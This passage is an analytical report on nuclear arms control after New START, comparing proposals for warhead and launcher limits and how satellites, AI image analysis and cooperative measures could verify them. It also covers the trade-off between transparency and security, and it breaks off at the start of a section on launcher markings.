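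New START covered only some of these other weapons. It excluded missiles built solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface. It also barred both countries from putting interceptors in launchers for long-range missiles, or long-range missiles in launchers for interceptors, which prevented a quick conversion but did not limit interceptors themselves. The treaty did cover conventional warheads on intercontinental and submarine missiles, because it counted re-entry vehicles regardless of what they carried. It did not cover conventional missiles with shorter ranges, including Dark Eagle, a US hypersonic missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from London or mainland China from Guam.

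Missile defence has since become a bigger issue. In 2025 Trump ordered plans for the system now called Golden Dome, which is to include many interceptors in space and defend the United States against "peer" adversaries as well as smaller ones. Kroenig and Rosenstein, who support a strong US nuclear force, call the order's aims a major departure from earlier policy on defending the US homeland. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China objected that the plan ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. The United States and Russia had recognised that link in New START's preamble and agreed that it would matter more as arsenals shrank.

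### Why software has no counting rule

Under New START, a missile began to count when it left the factory, a silo when its door was first in place and closed, and a bomber when its airframe left the workshop. Each of these physical events happens once, often where satellites can see it. To remove an item from the count, its owner had to destroy or convert it by an agreed procedure.

Engineers can copy targeting software in minutes, and deleting one copy does not show that the others are gone. A hundred copies might also be no more dangerous than one, since a single good program could search the pictures from every satellite a country owns.

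An agreement would have to measure how well the software finds launchers, which can change with an update. Each government would have to let its opponent test its program, and the tests would also teach the opponent how to deceive it. A treaty could not simply ban this type of software, because a program that recognises missile launchers works much like one that counts lorries, and an army could retrain a lorry-counting program to find launchers.

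Independent researchers face a similar problem. Kristensen and Korda can estimate the number of warheads on Russia's submarines, but they offer no number for AI in nuclear command systems. They report that AI now contributes to many of these systems and is assumed to be used mainly for support work such as maintenance and training. Governments could still agree on rules for how they use AI, but those rules would govern conduct and could not cap a quantity as a warhead limit does.

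### Keeping the old warhead limit

The simplest proposal is to keep limiting the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Putin offered to do so for a year, and Knox and the Quincy Institute both support keeping the old limits while the two countries negotiate. The main advantage is that both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers around these limits, so neither would have to change much.

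Kroenig and Rosenstein reject keeping the old New START limit. They want the United States to upload warheads now and to seek numerical limits only in an agreement that includes China, although they doubt that China would negotiate in good faith. They do not say how many warheads the United States needs, because they think only officials with access to classified information can work that out. Their objection about China is serious, since the old limit would not restrict the growth of China's arsenal. It would also leave out stored warheads, shorter-range weapons, Russia's Burevestnik and Poseidon, and everything that affects whether nuclear forces could survive an attack.

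### One ceiling for all warheads

CSIS describes a treaty that would set a single limit on all nuclear warheads, deployed or stored, strategic or not, and let each country choose its own mix. The first Trump administration wanted something similar. Such a treaty would address the main US complaint about Russia's shorter-range weapons. Because it would count only warheads, negotiators wouldn't have to decide how to count missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional ones. It would also cover stored warheads that a country could quickly deploy.

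Under a ceiling of 3,700 warheads, the United States would not have to cut any and Russia would have to cut about 700. Russia would probably want something in return, such as limits on missile defence. The parties would also have to decide whether to count retired warheads that are still intact, of which the United States has about 1,340 and Russia about 1,020. Confirming the totals would be the hardest part, since warheads are small and usually kept in bunkers.

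This plan would give China a lower ceiling than the other two countries, and CSIS considers China highly unlikely to accept it. The lower ceiling would be especially unattractive if the United States could keep improving its tracking and missile defences, because China would have fewer weapons and might lose a larger share of them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome. That would at least give China a reason to accept a smaller arsenal, which appeals to fairness have not done.

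### Counting only launchers

In *The 700 Club*, published two days after the Shenzhen summit, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, so none would have to make cuts. Missiles and bombers can be counted by satellite, so Lewis thinks the pledge would need no inspections, only a political commitment and a list of the systems covered.

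Lewis acknowledges that the old rules fit China awkwardly, especially its empty silos and its H-6N bomber, and that the pledge would not stop China from catching up in warheads. It also would not stop the United States or Russia from uploading, or adding warheads to existing missiles. The United States could add some 1,350 warheads this way without deploying new launchers. Limits on launchers alone can encourage uploading. After the first US-Soviet agreement froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, both countries put more warheads on each missile, which increased the temptation to strike first.

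If a treaty counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, as START I did, loading more warheads onto a missile would not change the count. Morić and Korda include this among their options for a treaty without inspectors. The number would be difficult to choose. The United States had 220 submarine missiles loaded in 2022, and each can carry eight warheads. Counted at eight each, they would total 1,760, more than New START's limit for all deployed warheads, although they carry only about 970. Counted at four or five each, they would leave the United States free to add hundreds of warheads without changing its total.

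Despite these faults, Lewis's proposal looks the easiest to agree on, and it is mainly meant to allow time for talks. It would do little for a government worried mainly that AI will make its launchers easy to find, because it would stop that government from building many more launchers.

### Counting the hardware that AI needs

A treaty could instead limit the equipment that turns better software into a military advantage. Interceptors are the clearest candidate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited them, and from 1974 it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 each at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. The Quincy Institute would include Dark Eagle, Burevestnik and Poseidon in a successor to New START. Morić and Korda think arms control will eventually have to deal with missile defence, space, cyber weapons and AI.

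A cap on interceptors would limit how many warheads a defense could stop, however good its software. If each interceptor can stop at most one warhead and has a 50% chance of doing so, 100 interceptors would stop 50 warheads on average. Better software might raise that to 90 without any visible change, but 100 interceptors could never stop more than 100 warheads. An opponent could plan around that maximum. Conventional missiles have a similar upper limit if each can destroy only one launcher.

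Better software can extract more from the same satellite pictures, but a cap below the roughly 50 radar satellites that MacDonald thought necessary for tracking mobile launchers would still leave gaps in coverage. However, commercial companies also own many radar satellites, and verifying the treaty would require them.

Conventional missiles would be the hardest to cap. Russia is using them in Ukraine, the United States wants them for a possible war in the Pacific, and stocks can change from week to week. Interceptors in space would be easier to count. The United States has not yet deployed a large force of them, so a limit agreed now would mean giving up a plan, which is usually easier than scrapping weapons. However, Trump has made the plan one of his main defence projects.

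## Whether satellites and AI can replace inspectors

Lewis's pledge would need no inspectors, but it would leave warheads uncounted. Russia has not admitted inspectors since 2020, and China has never agreed to such visits. Morić and Korda argue that satellites and AI could check a warhead limit too, if each government made its weapons visible to the other's satellites. If they are right, negotiators could drop the demand for inspections, which is one of those that Russia and China most resist.

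### Earlier limits without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union had already limited their forces without inspectors under SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the treaty's main limits were 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, falling to 2,250 from the end of 1981, and 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries observed it until 1986. Each checked the other's compliance with satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence.

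SALT II treated every missile of a type that had been flight-tested with several warheads as a multiple-warhead missile. Each side could monitor the other's test flights, so neither had to count the warheads on each missile. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for counting launchers from space but a poor one for counting the warheads on a particular missile.

In January 2025, the US State Department concluded that Russia had made no large-scale breach of New START, although no US inspector had visited a Russian base for almost five years. Morić and Korda infer that remote monitoring can detect significant violations even when the other side does not cooperate. That seems right for large violations, but the State Department could not rule out a small excess of warheads in the same assessment. US analysts also knew what a normal Russian base looked like from years of declarations and inspection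 reports, which they do not have for China.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well past verification systems worked. Those that combined inspections with satellites, including New START's, had no known major failures, although there were few known attempts to cheat them. Some weaker systems failed, most clearly the early system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, whose inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Satellites can observe undeclared sites but not what happens inside buildings.

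### How the scheme would work

National technical means work as long as the other side does not interfere with them. Morić and Korda want governments to go further and use "cooperative technical means", in which states agree to expose their forces to each other's remote sensors. Earlier treaties have included such steps. Under START I, either country could ask to see the other's mobile launchers, and the host would open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them (Glaser and Niemeyer, *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, 2021). Under New START, a country that scrapped a bomber could cut up the fuselage and leave it in the open for at least 60 days.

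The scheme starts with declarations. The United States and Russia would recommit to New START's limits and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. They would again notify each other when weapons left a factory or went out of service, and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They could also give notice before loading a missile, which New START did not require. A joint commission would handle disputes. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal understanding with no fixed term, and other countries could join later.

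For bombers, radar satellites would monitor air bases, and AI would find the aircraft in the images, classify them by type and count them. When the sky cleared, the system would direct sharper optical cameras at the base to read a code painted on each bomber's wings or fuselage. Analysts would look up the code in the shared database to check whether the bomber was where its owner had said it would be. The painted codes would replace the identifiers that New START inspectors read on the ground.

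Mobile launchers could carry similar codes, or simpler markings for each base, and crews could remove these before going out on patrol. Satellites could then count the launchers at a base without being able to follow each one around the country. New START's inspections were weak on mobile launchers because Russia had an hour after the United States announced a visit before it had to lock down the base, and that was often long enough to drive them out.

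To learn whether a silo held a missile, the inspecting country would choose the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. They could do the same with the hatches of a submarine in port. The host could cover any parts of the interior that the agreement did not concern. A country that kept submarines in an underground base would have to announce each departure and show the submarine to satellites before it went to sea.

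Counting warheads would take the most cooperation. The inspecting country would choose a missile at short notice, and the host's crew would lift off the front section, uncover it and leave the re-entry vehicles in the open while a satellite passed. Morić and Korda think the crew would not need to cover the re-entry vehicles, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away could not reveal how they were built. That would remove an old source of dispute, since Russian inspectors had complained about the hard covers the United States put over the re-entry vehicles on its Trident submarine missiles.

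Morić and Korda also point out that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is usually a better warning sign. This may be the best argument for their scheme. If one government asked to see inside a particular silo and the other kept the door shut, the first would know at once that something was wrong, though not what, and could show the public the pictures.

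### How sharp the pictures must be

The resolution of a satellite image is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. The table lists the resolution required for different tasks, according to 1990s US government guidance that Morić and Korda reproduce or cite.

| Task | Resolution needed |
|---|---|
| Notice a ship or submarine | 10–30 m |
| Notice an aircraft | 4.5 m |
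| See the vehicles that load a silo | 2.5–4.5 m |
| See that a silo door is open | 1.2–2.5 m |
| Tell one type of aircraft from another | 1 m |
| Tell one type of vehicle from another | 0.3 m |
| Describe a vehicle in detail | 0.06 m |

The best commercial satellites have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is good enough for every task in the table except possibly the last, telling a loaded launcher from an empty one. Morić and Korda include a commercial satellite picture of a submarine with its hatches open, in which five bumps could be either missile canisters or the seals that keep water out.

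Government satellites capture more detail. In 2019 Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur analysts worked out which US satellite had probably taken it. The photograph showed that such satellites can achieve a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. Morić and Korda think it feasible to tell whether a silo is loaded at that resolution in good weather. A host country might cheat by putting an inflatable missile in the silo or hiding a real one under a cover. If it wanted to cooperate, it could make the job easier by lighting the silo, painting the missile in distinctive colours or placing a radar reflector in an empty silo.

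Counting re-entry vehicles is harder. A typical one is roughly half a metre across at its base, so it would span fewer than two pixels at 30-centimetre resolution and about five at 10-centimetre resolution. For now, a warhead count would probably depend on government satellites. This weakens one attraction of the scheme, that governments could publish commercial pictures of a violation without revealing what their own satellites can do.

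Commercial satellite pictures are getting sharper, however. In 2021 the US company Albedo received a licence to sell images with 10-centimetre resolution, taken from a very low orbit. Two older companies sharpen their pictures with software and say the result is equivalent to 15-centimetre resolution. Software cannot reliably restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the sharpened pictures would make poor evidence in a dispute over one extra warhead.

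Access to good images is also uneven. Glaser and Niemeyer's 2021 list of the commercial satellites with the sharpest images included American, Chinese, Israeli, German and Finnish satellites, but no Russian ones. Russia would have to buy images from companies in countries it distrusts unless its own military satellites were good enough for every task.

Satellites also have to pass over often enough. A 2000 report from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that loading an SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and requires heavy vehicles that are easy to see from orbit. If the gap between passes was always shorter than 12 hours, at least one satellite would see each loading. With longer gaps, the crew could look up the satellites' orbits and work between passes. In simulations that Morić and Korda cite, commercial satellites alone produced sharp enough images and passed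 over often enough to catch such operations.

Adding warheads to a missile already in its silo could be quicker, because the crew would have to remove only the front section, which takes several hours. It could also pass for routine maintenance. Morić and Korda argue that a country working on its missiles much more often than usual would attract suspicion. Watching for such activity would probably reveal a rapid upload of hundreds of warheads, but not a few dozen added over several years.

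### What AI adds

Some of the counting does not need AI. Russia has about 60 nuclear bombers at a small number of bases, and a few analysts could count them every day. In two months of 2021, independent researchers using satellite pictures found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. They could spot the silos because digging them requires special equipment and leaves large piles of earth. Digging a silo for a US Minuteman missile, which is about 24 metres deep, produces some 1,100 cubic metres of soil.

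AI becomes more useful as the number of pictures grows. If satellites photographed 400 silos twice a day, analysts would receive 292,000 pictures a year, nearly all of them showing a closed silo door. Glaser and Niemeyer describe a sensible division of labour in which software flags changes and people evaluate them. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in 1,000, analysts would have fewer than 300 false alarms a year to check, which a small team could handle. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, they would have about 2,900 a year, or eight a day.

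The software needs examples to learn from, and examples from one country may not help much with another. US silo covers slide sideways, for instance, while Russian ones open upwards. Some differences are also tiny. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a fin on each side of the fuselage that conventional B-52s lack, but each fin is only about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a good commercial satellite image. Whether biased training data could distort AI analysis of nuclear forces is still a research question. *Sara Al-Sayed*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' profile of one of its fellows, lists it among other subjects.

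A cooperative scheme would ease the shortage of examples. If Russia declared which bombers were at which base, engineers could use the declarations to label new pictures of each base, then train and test their software on them. China publishes no such declarations, so software would probably be least reliable for the country whose forces outsiders know least about. But a country that supplies the examples could also corrupt them by displaying its weapons with a feature they lack in normal service, so that the software learned to look for the wrong thing.

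When the software reports a violation, the accused government will want to know why. A score from a secret program would persuade nobody, and publishing the program would help the other side to deceive it. Mayhew and colleagues advise negotiators to choose methods that they can explain easily to decision-makers, base managers and the public. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after the two sides failed to settle accusations of cheating, and Mayhew and colleagues draw from it the lesson that governments tend to harden their positions once such a dispute becomes public. It would therefore be safer to use AI to decide where to point a camera, and to base any accusation on a picture that people on both sides can examine.

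Governments may also be slow to adopt the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) studied how to detect countries secretly building their first bomb, which is a different problem from monitoring existing arsenals. They expect AI to help these countries hide their programs as well as help others find them, and they fear that concerns about secrecy, sovereignty and testing may delay the use of effective detection software for years. They assumed the rates of progress in their model rather than measuring them, so the model cannot show whether AI will help concealment or detection more. The United States and Russia have large intelligence agencies and could probably adopt the technology faster than an international inspectorate.

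### How many missiles to check

Even perfect pictures would cover only some of the missiles, because a host would not agree to open all of them. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. The inspecting country picks 18 different missiles at random and counts the warheads on each one accurately. The chance that it misses all 40 is

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (343/383) ≈ 0.14,

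so it has a probability of about 0.86 of finding at least one. If only ten missiles carry extra warheads, the probability falls to 0.37.

| Missiles checked | If 40 of 400 carry extra warheads | If 10 of 400 do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 60 | more than 0.99 | 0.81 |

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Morić and Korda expect countries to accept more checks by satellite than by inspectors, because no foreigners would have to visit their bases. If the pictures were as reliable as an inspector's count, satellites making 60 checks a year would do much better than New START's inspectors.

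Sixty is still a lot, because a crew would have to take the front section off a missile more than once a week and leave it out in the open, possibly until the clouds clear. Opening a silo door is much less work, so a country might agree to dozens of door openings but only a few warhead counts.

Errors also matter more as the number of checks grows. If each look had only an 80% chance of recognising an extra warhead, the chance that 60 looks would find at least one of the ten violations would fall from 81% to about 72%. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If each look had a 2% chance of wrongly identifying an extra warhead, 60 looks at a country with no violations would have a 70% chance of producing at least one false accusation. The parties would need a quick way to settle doubts, such as a second look at the same missile with a different satellite.

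How much cheating verification must detect depends on what the extra warheads could do. Two extra warheads on each of ten missiles would add 20, or 1.3% of New START's warhead limit, which would hardly change the balance. On 40 missiles they would add 80, or about 5%. Mayhew and colleagues note that the same percentage matters more as arsenals shrink. Hiding 10% of 4,000 warheads would gain a country little, but hiding 10% of 100 might gain it a great deal. Satellite checks are therefore better suited to a freeze at present levels than to deep cuts.

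Statistics can show the odds but not how much risk is acceptable. When the United States and the Soviet Union argued in 1963 over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban, neither government's number came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. Similarly, a US Senate could reject 60 satellite checks if it distrusted Russia, or accept 18 if it wanted a treaty.

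### Camouflage and forged evidence

A government that wanted to exceed a limit could try to fool the software that analyses satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) cites research on "adversarial patches", patterns that can stop software from recognising an object. A country over its bomber limit might paint one on each extra aircraft. A human analyst would probably still recognise the bomber, and might wonder about the odd pattern. Analysts should therefore check a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing, as well as those it flagged.

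Forged pictures are also a danger, especially when the host supplies them. Glaser and Niemeyer discuss "virtual inspections", in which the host's own staff carry a camera through a sensitive building while the inspector watches from outside or from another country. The host could pass off an old recording as live video, and AI can now generate convincing footage of a place that does not exist. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest putting objects or patterns in the scene that change every few moments and that only the inspector knows in advance. This defeats a recording, but a forger who can insert the pattern into generated video in real time might still fool the inspector.

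Satellite images are harder to forge because the host does not control the camera. A government could also buy pictures of the same site from companies in several countries, and a forger would have to alter all of them in the same way. Having several independent sources would also help if the accused government claimed that genuine pictures were AI fakes.

### Proving restraint without a treaty

The FAS scheme needs two governments to agree on what to show each other. *Verification Without a Treaty*, by Patton and Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out a way for one government to act alone. In "demonstrative verification", a state publicly commits itself to a limit, publishes the procedure it will use to prove that it is complying, and relies on commercial satellites that anyone can use.

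Their main example is a country that has 300 silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It wants to prove that the other 200 are empty without revealing which ones they are. The procedure has five steps:

1. The government publishes a list of all 300 silos and their locations.
2. It secretly lists the 200 empty silos and publishes a coded "hash" of each entry. Anyone who later sees an entry can check that it matches its hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the silo.
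3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two hashes. Patton and Podvig suggest a Chilean university service that draws on earthquake signals and public transport data, or the EuroMillions lottery.
4. The government reveals the two silos behind those hashes, and a second random choice picks one of them.
5. It opens that silo for satellites to see.

After ten years, the government would have opened only 20 of its silos. If it had secretly loaded 50 of the 200 silos it listed as empty, each demonstration would have a 25% chance of revealing a loaded one. The chance of exposure would reach 68% after two years and more than 99% after ten. To avoid exposure, the government would have to unload all 50 before every demonstration and reload them afterwards, and satellites would probably detect this.

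A dishonest government could do better by listing some empty silos twice. It could then load 50 silos and leave them off the list, and any silo drawn would be empty. The procedure picks two hashes at a time to catch duplicates, but with 50 duplicates among 200 entries, the chance that a pair matches is only about one in 400. If the government kept the same list for ten years, the 40 entries it revealed would have roughly an 86% chance of including a matching pair. Patton and Podvig would let the government draw up a new list whenever it liked, so that it could move missiles between silos, but this would remove most of that protection.

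The notice period also looks too long. Patton and Podvig would pick the silo a day ahead, which they think leaves too little time to remove a missile. But if loading an SS-18 takes about 12 hours, unloading one might well take less than a day, so a few hours' notice would be safer.

One proposal for showing that a silo is empty is to leave its door open for days. Missiles and especially warheads need a controlled environment, so a country would be unlikely to expose a loaded silo to the weather for that long. Satellites would need only to see that the door was open, which they can do at a resolution of one or two metres. This works for silos that can withstand the exhaust of a missile igniting inside them, such as those for the US Minuteman and the Russian SS-19. For other silos, the government could broadcast the opening live and paint a distinctive mark beside the silo, which satellites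 could find afterwards to confirm the location.

The method could suit China, which is thought to have loaded only about 30 of its roughly 350 new silos. China could show that most of them are empty without joining talks or accepting a formal cap. But the government designs and runs the test itself, so its opponents cannot demand to see a silo they find suspicious. Patton and Podvig have proposed a field experiment, perhaps at one of the 50 US silos that stand empty.

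### Warheads in storage

Stored warheads are hard to monitor from space, partly because they can travel in ordinary-looking vehicles. Glaser and Niemeyer think satellites could confirm limits on launchers but are unlikely to be the main way to confirm limits on warheads.

Satellites can still help to show that nobody has moved anything. A radar satellite records the phase of the returning signal as well as its strength, and the phase changes if the ground has shifted even slightly between two passes. By comparing images from the two passes, analysts can find tyre tracks that an ordinary camera would miss. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around a warhead store with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that a passing lorry would leave a clear trace. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any removal of warheads, because the crew would need heavy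 machinery to shift them.

Patton and Podvig propose that a country could use similar barriers to send a signal on its own during a crisis. They would fit the barriers with metal reflectors, or use shipping containers instead, and test whether a satellite can tell that someone has moved a barrier and put it back. Radar satellites already measure landslides and sinking buildings precisely, but there is less evidence that they can measure the movement of small objects near a bunker as precisely.

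Such methods show whether a bunker has stayed shut, but not how many warheads were inside when it closed. A country could also keep warheads in an undeclared store. Morić and Korda reply that a hidden stockpile large enough to matter would need fences, guards and bunkers that satellites could eventually recognise. Their argument is plausible for hundreds of warheads but much less so for ten.

### Confirming that a warhead is real

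A picture also cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. This may not matter much for a cap on deployed warheads, since the treaty can count every re-entry vehicle, as New START did, and use the total as an upper limit on the number of warheads. But it matters a great deal if a country promises to dismantle warheads, because it could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

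Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays detectors can pick up from a few metres away, but not from orbit. Mayhew and colleagues describe two main ways to use this radiation to authenticate a warhead (confirm that it is real). An attribute test checks whether measurements such as the energy of the gamma rays fall within an agreed range. A template test compares the object with a reference warhead, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

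Both kinds of test could reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so engineers put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector that shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The inspector has to trust that the equipment has not been rigged to show a pass every time, and the host has to trust that it is not secretly storing the measurements. Both sides therefore want to examine the device and to prevent the other from having unsupervised access to it.

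Zero-knowledge methods try to solve both problems by proving that an object is a genuine warhead without revealing anything else about it. In one design, the host preloads the detectors with the reverse of the radiation pattern a real warhead should produce. A real warhead cancels the pattern and leaves a blank result, while a fake leaves a visible mismatch. The inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test, so a host that loads a false pattern risks being caught.

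No treaty has yet used any of these methods. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency came closest between 1996 and 2002, when they developed an attribute test with an information barrier for surplus weapons material. Political support faded before they could use it, and their work had covered only plutonium.

A less intrusive option is to track warheads without testing them. Each country would declare its warheads, and sensors and seals would confirm that none left the agreed sites without notice. Glaser and Niemeyer describe seals that display a constantly changing code, which the host would read out to inspectors in another country on request. Inspectors might need to be present only once, when the two sides sealed the containers. AI could help watch the cameras and check the records, but each country would still have to let foreign equipment into some of its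 most secret buildings. The single ceiling on all warheads that CSIS describes would depend on that access.

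## Whether information shared for verification would help an attacker

To prove it is keeping to a nuclear limit, a country has to reveal information about its forces that an opponent might use to attack them. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. AI could make it worse by helping analysts learn more from the same records. But the danger depends heavily on the kind of information, and most of what a country must reveal to verify a cap on warheads or launchers would be of little use to an attacker.

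### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so together could keep the same balance of power and save money. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a government could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect its forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that allowing such inspections is often too dangerous.

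In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and another state watches it. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the watcher is likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** the watcher does not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or by starting an arms race.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the chance that the watcher detects an attempt to cheat before it succeeds, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both states, so they will not reach a deal.

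In slightly simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within a given period, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if the watcher caught and punished it. *S* is the most the deal can offer the cheater for complying, which the cheater loses if the watcher detects the attempt. The factor δ discounts the future and is close to 1. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 100, the watcher needs at least a 39% chance of detecting the attempt. If the weapons are worth twice as much to the cheater, the watcher needs a 94% chance.

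The more a hidden weapon could change the balance of power, the more closely the other side has to watch. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

How much inspection a state can accept depends on what else inspectors would see. If they learned only whether a country was cheating, the two states could always agree on enough inspection to make a deal work, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreement is difficult because the inspected sites also hold other secrets. States can avoid this problem when their own satellites and spies can monitor compliance without the other side's help.

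AI can change both how much access the watcher needs and how much the other country can safely allow. Suppose access is measured from 0 to 10, the watcher needs at least level 4, and the other country can safely allow up to level 6. If better software lowers the watcher's minimum to 2 and the safe maximum to 3, a deal is still possible, but not if the safe maximum falls to 1.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier. She asks how a new technology affects what a state can observe by itself, whether the parties can demonstrate control over the information, and whether it helps them hide things. AI helps a state observe more by itself, since it can search the state's own satellite pictures. But it makes control over information hard to demonstrate, because a state cannot see what conclusions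 an opponent's software has drawn from a set of records. It can also help a country plan how to hide things.

### Iraq, battleships and a missile factory

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, so many US officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

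Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that inspections would show France how little help Britain could offer against Germany.

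The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that verification helps an attacker. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks it proposed monitoring a single Soviet missile factory. US engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy did more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

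These cases make it plausible that fear of espionage has blocked agreements, but they do not show how often it was the deciding factor. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off was one of several causes. The Soviet change of mind also came under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

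Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before they need to solve the espionage problem. The United States, Russia and China are barely open to one, so the trade-off is a weak explanation for the present deadlock, though it could still limit what negotiators can agree on later.

### Weapons that are easy to recognise

Some weapons are easier than others to verify without exposing secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely at a weapon that is hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

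Long-range missiles do well on both properties, but they did not always. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits.

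Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had become easier to recognise. The two explanations are compatible, and both are encouraging for a new treaty. An intercontinental missile on a truck has no civilian equivalent, and its base contains little besides missiles and the people who look after them.

Shorter-range missiles are a less favourable case for sharing information because armies use them for many purposes, often with conventional warheads. Inspectors sent to count nuclear missiles could learn a lot about a country's plans for conventional war. American and Soviet officials worried about this with intermediate-range missiles, and their treaty ended inspections after a set period. The same concern would arise with Russia's Iskander missiles and China's regional forces.

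### What each kind of data reveals

The facts shared through New START's declarations and notifications varied widely in sensitivity. The table lists the main kinds of information from least to most dangerous. The treaty required the parties to share the first four but not patrol patterns, which an opponent would have to work out.

| Data | Use in verification | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
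| Total numbers | Shows whether a country is under the cap | Little, unless the force is small |
| Base locations | Tells the other side where to count | Little, since satellites can see the bases |
| Identifiers on launchers | Exposes unlisted launchers and double counting | Helps to link sightings of the same launcher |
| Notices of movements | Keeps the database current and guides satellites | Shows where a launcher is on a particular day |
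| Patrol patterns | Almost none | Shows where and when to search |

Totals and base locations stay the same for months or years, which makes them useful for verification, but they do not help an attacker hit a launcher that has left its base. Patrol patterns would help an attacker do that, but they are not useful for verifying a cap, which limits how many launchers a country has regardless of where they are.

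Movement notices are the hardest to classify because their danger depends on timing. Notice that a launcher will leave tomorrow by a particular road could help an attacker follow it, but notice that it reached a repair plant last week is probably too old to be of much use.

Earlier treaties dealt with the same problem. Amy Woolf, a specialist in nuclear policy, describes their rules for mobile missiles in a chapter of Podvig's *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022). START I confined these missiles to designated areas but let them leave their bases for exercises. The owner gave notice before and after each exercise, and inspectors could then visit the base to check that it held no more missiles than declared. This let the two countries account for every declared missile without tracking each one.

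Designated areas can be so large that knowing them helps an attacker little. If one warhead covers 50 square kilometres, as assumed earlier, and a launcher could be anywhere within 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, an attacker would need about 2,000 warheads to cover the area. That is more than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads New START allowed each side.

### A launcher marked only at its base

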